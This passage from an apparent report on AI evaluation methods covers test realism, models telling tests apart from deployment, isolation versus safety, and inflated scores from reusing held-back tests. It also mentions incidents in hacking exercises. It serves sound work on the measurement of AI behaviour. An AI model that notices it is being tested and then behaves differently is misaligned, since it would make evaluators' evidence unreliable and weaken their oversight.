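More realistic tests would reduce the problem by making it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated test sessions that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real deployment data, so realistic tests are possible, at least for those models and that setting. Realism is harder to achieve in Anthropic's hacking scenarios, because another language model writes the messages that are supposed to come from people, and the tested model may notice.

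Realism also conflicts with safety. Access to the open internet made AISI's exercises more like real hacking, but it also allowed the models to reach real people, and AISI no longer enables it by default. Isolating a test protects outsiders but makes the test less like deployment, so the tests with the highest ρ may be ones that a responsible team can't run.

Realism also can't help with a situation nobody thought of, and neither criterion can select a test that isn't among the candidates. Before the incidents, for example, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits.

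Held-back tests, which the developers never see, protect against training and patching, but their scores become less reliable as the tests are reused. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a system on the same 100 held-back tests and keeps the best. Even if every version would pass half of all such tests, the best one is expected to score about 59%. This can happen without the developers seeing any tests, because the reported scores influence which version they keep.

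Dwork and colleagues showed in *The reusable holdout* (2015) how much reusing held-back data can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 variables and random labels, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst who used the held-back data to choose variables, and then measured accuracy on the same data, would have reported about 63%.

One remedy is to release less information about the held-back data. The analyst submits a question, and a program computes the answer on both the open data and the held-back data. If the two answers are close, the program returns the one from the open data, which reveals almost nothing about the held-back data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-back answer with some noise added. The analyst can ask a great many questions this way, as long as few of them reveal a real difference between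 the two datasets.

An evaluator could deal with a developer in the same way, but it would need far more than 20 runs. The pass rate on 20 pass-or-fail tests has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so the threshold would have to be wide enough to hide most of the differences that matter. The method also assumes that the held-back data are a random sample, which tests selected by mutual information or IMSPE are not. For expensive agent tests, the evaluator may have to write new ones. A new range like Zero Energy would take months to build, but once developers have learned from the results of an existing range, a pass by a later model will be weaker evidence than a pass by the first.
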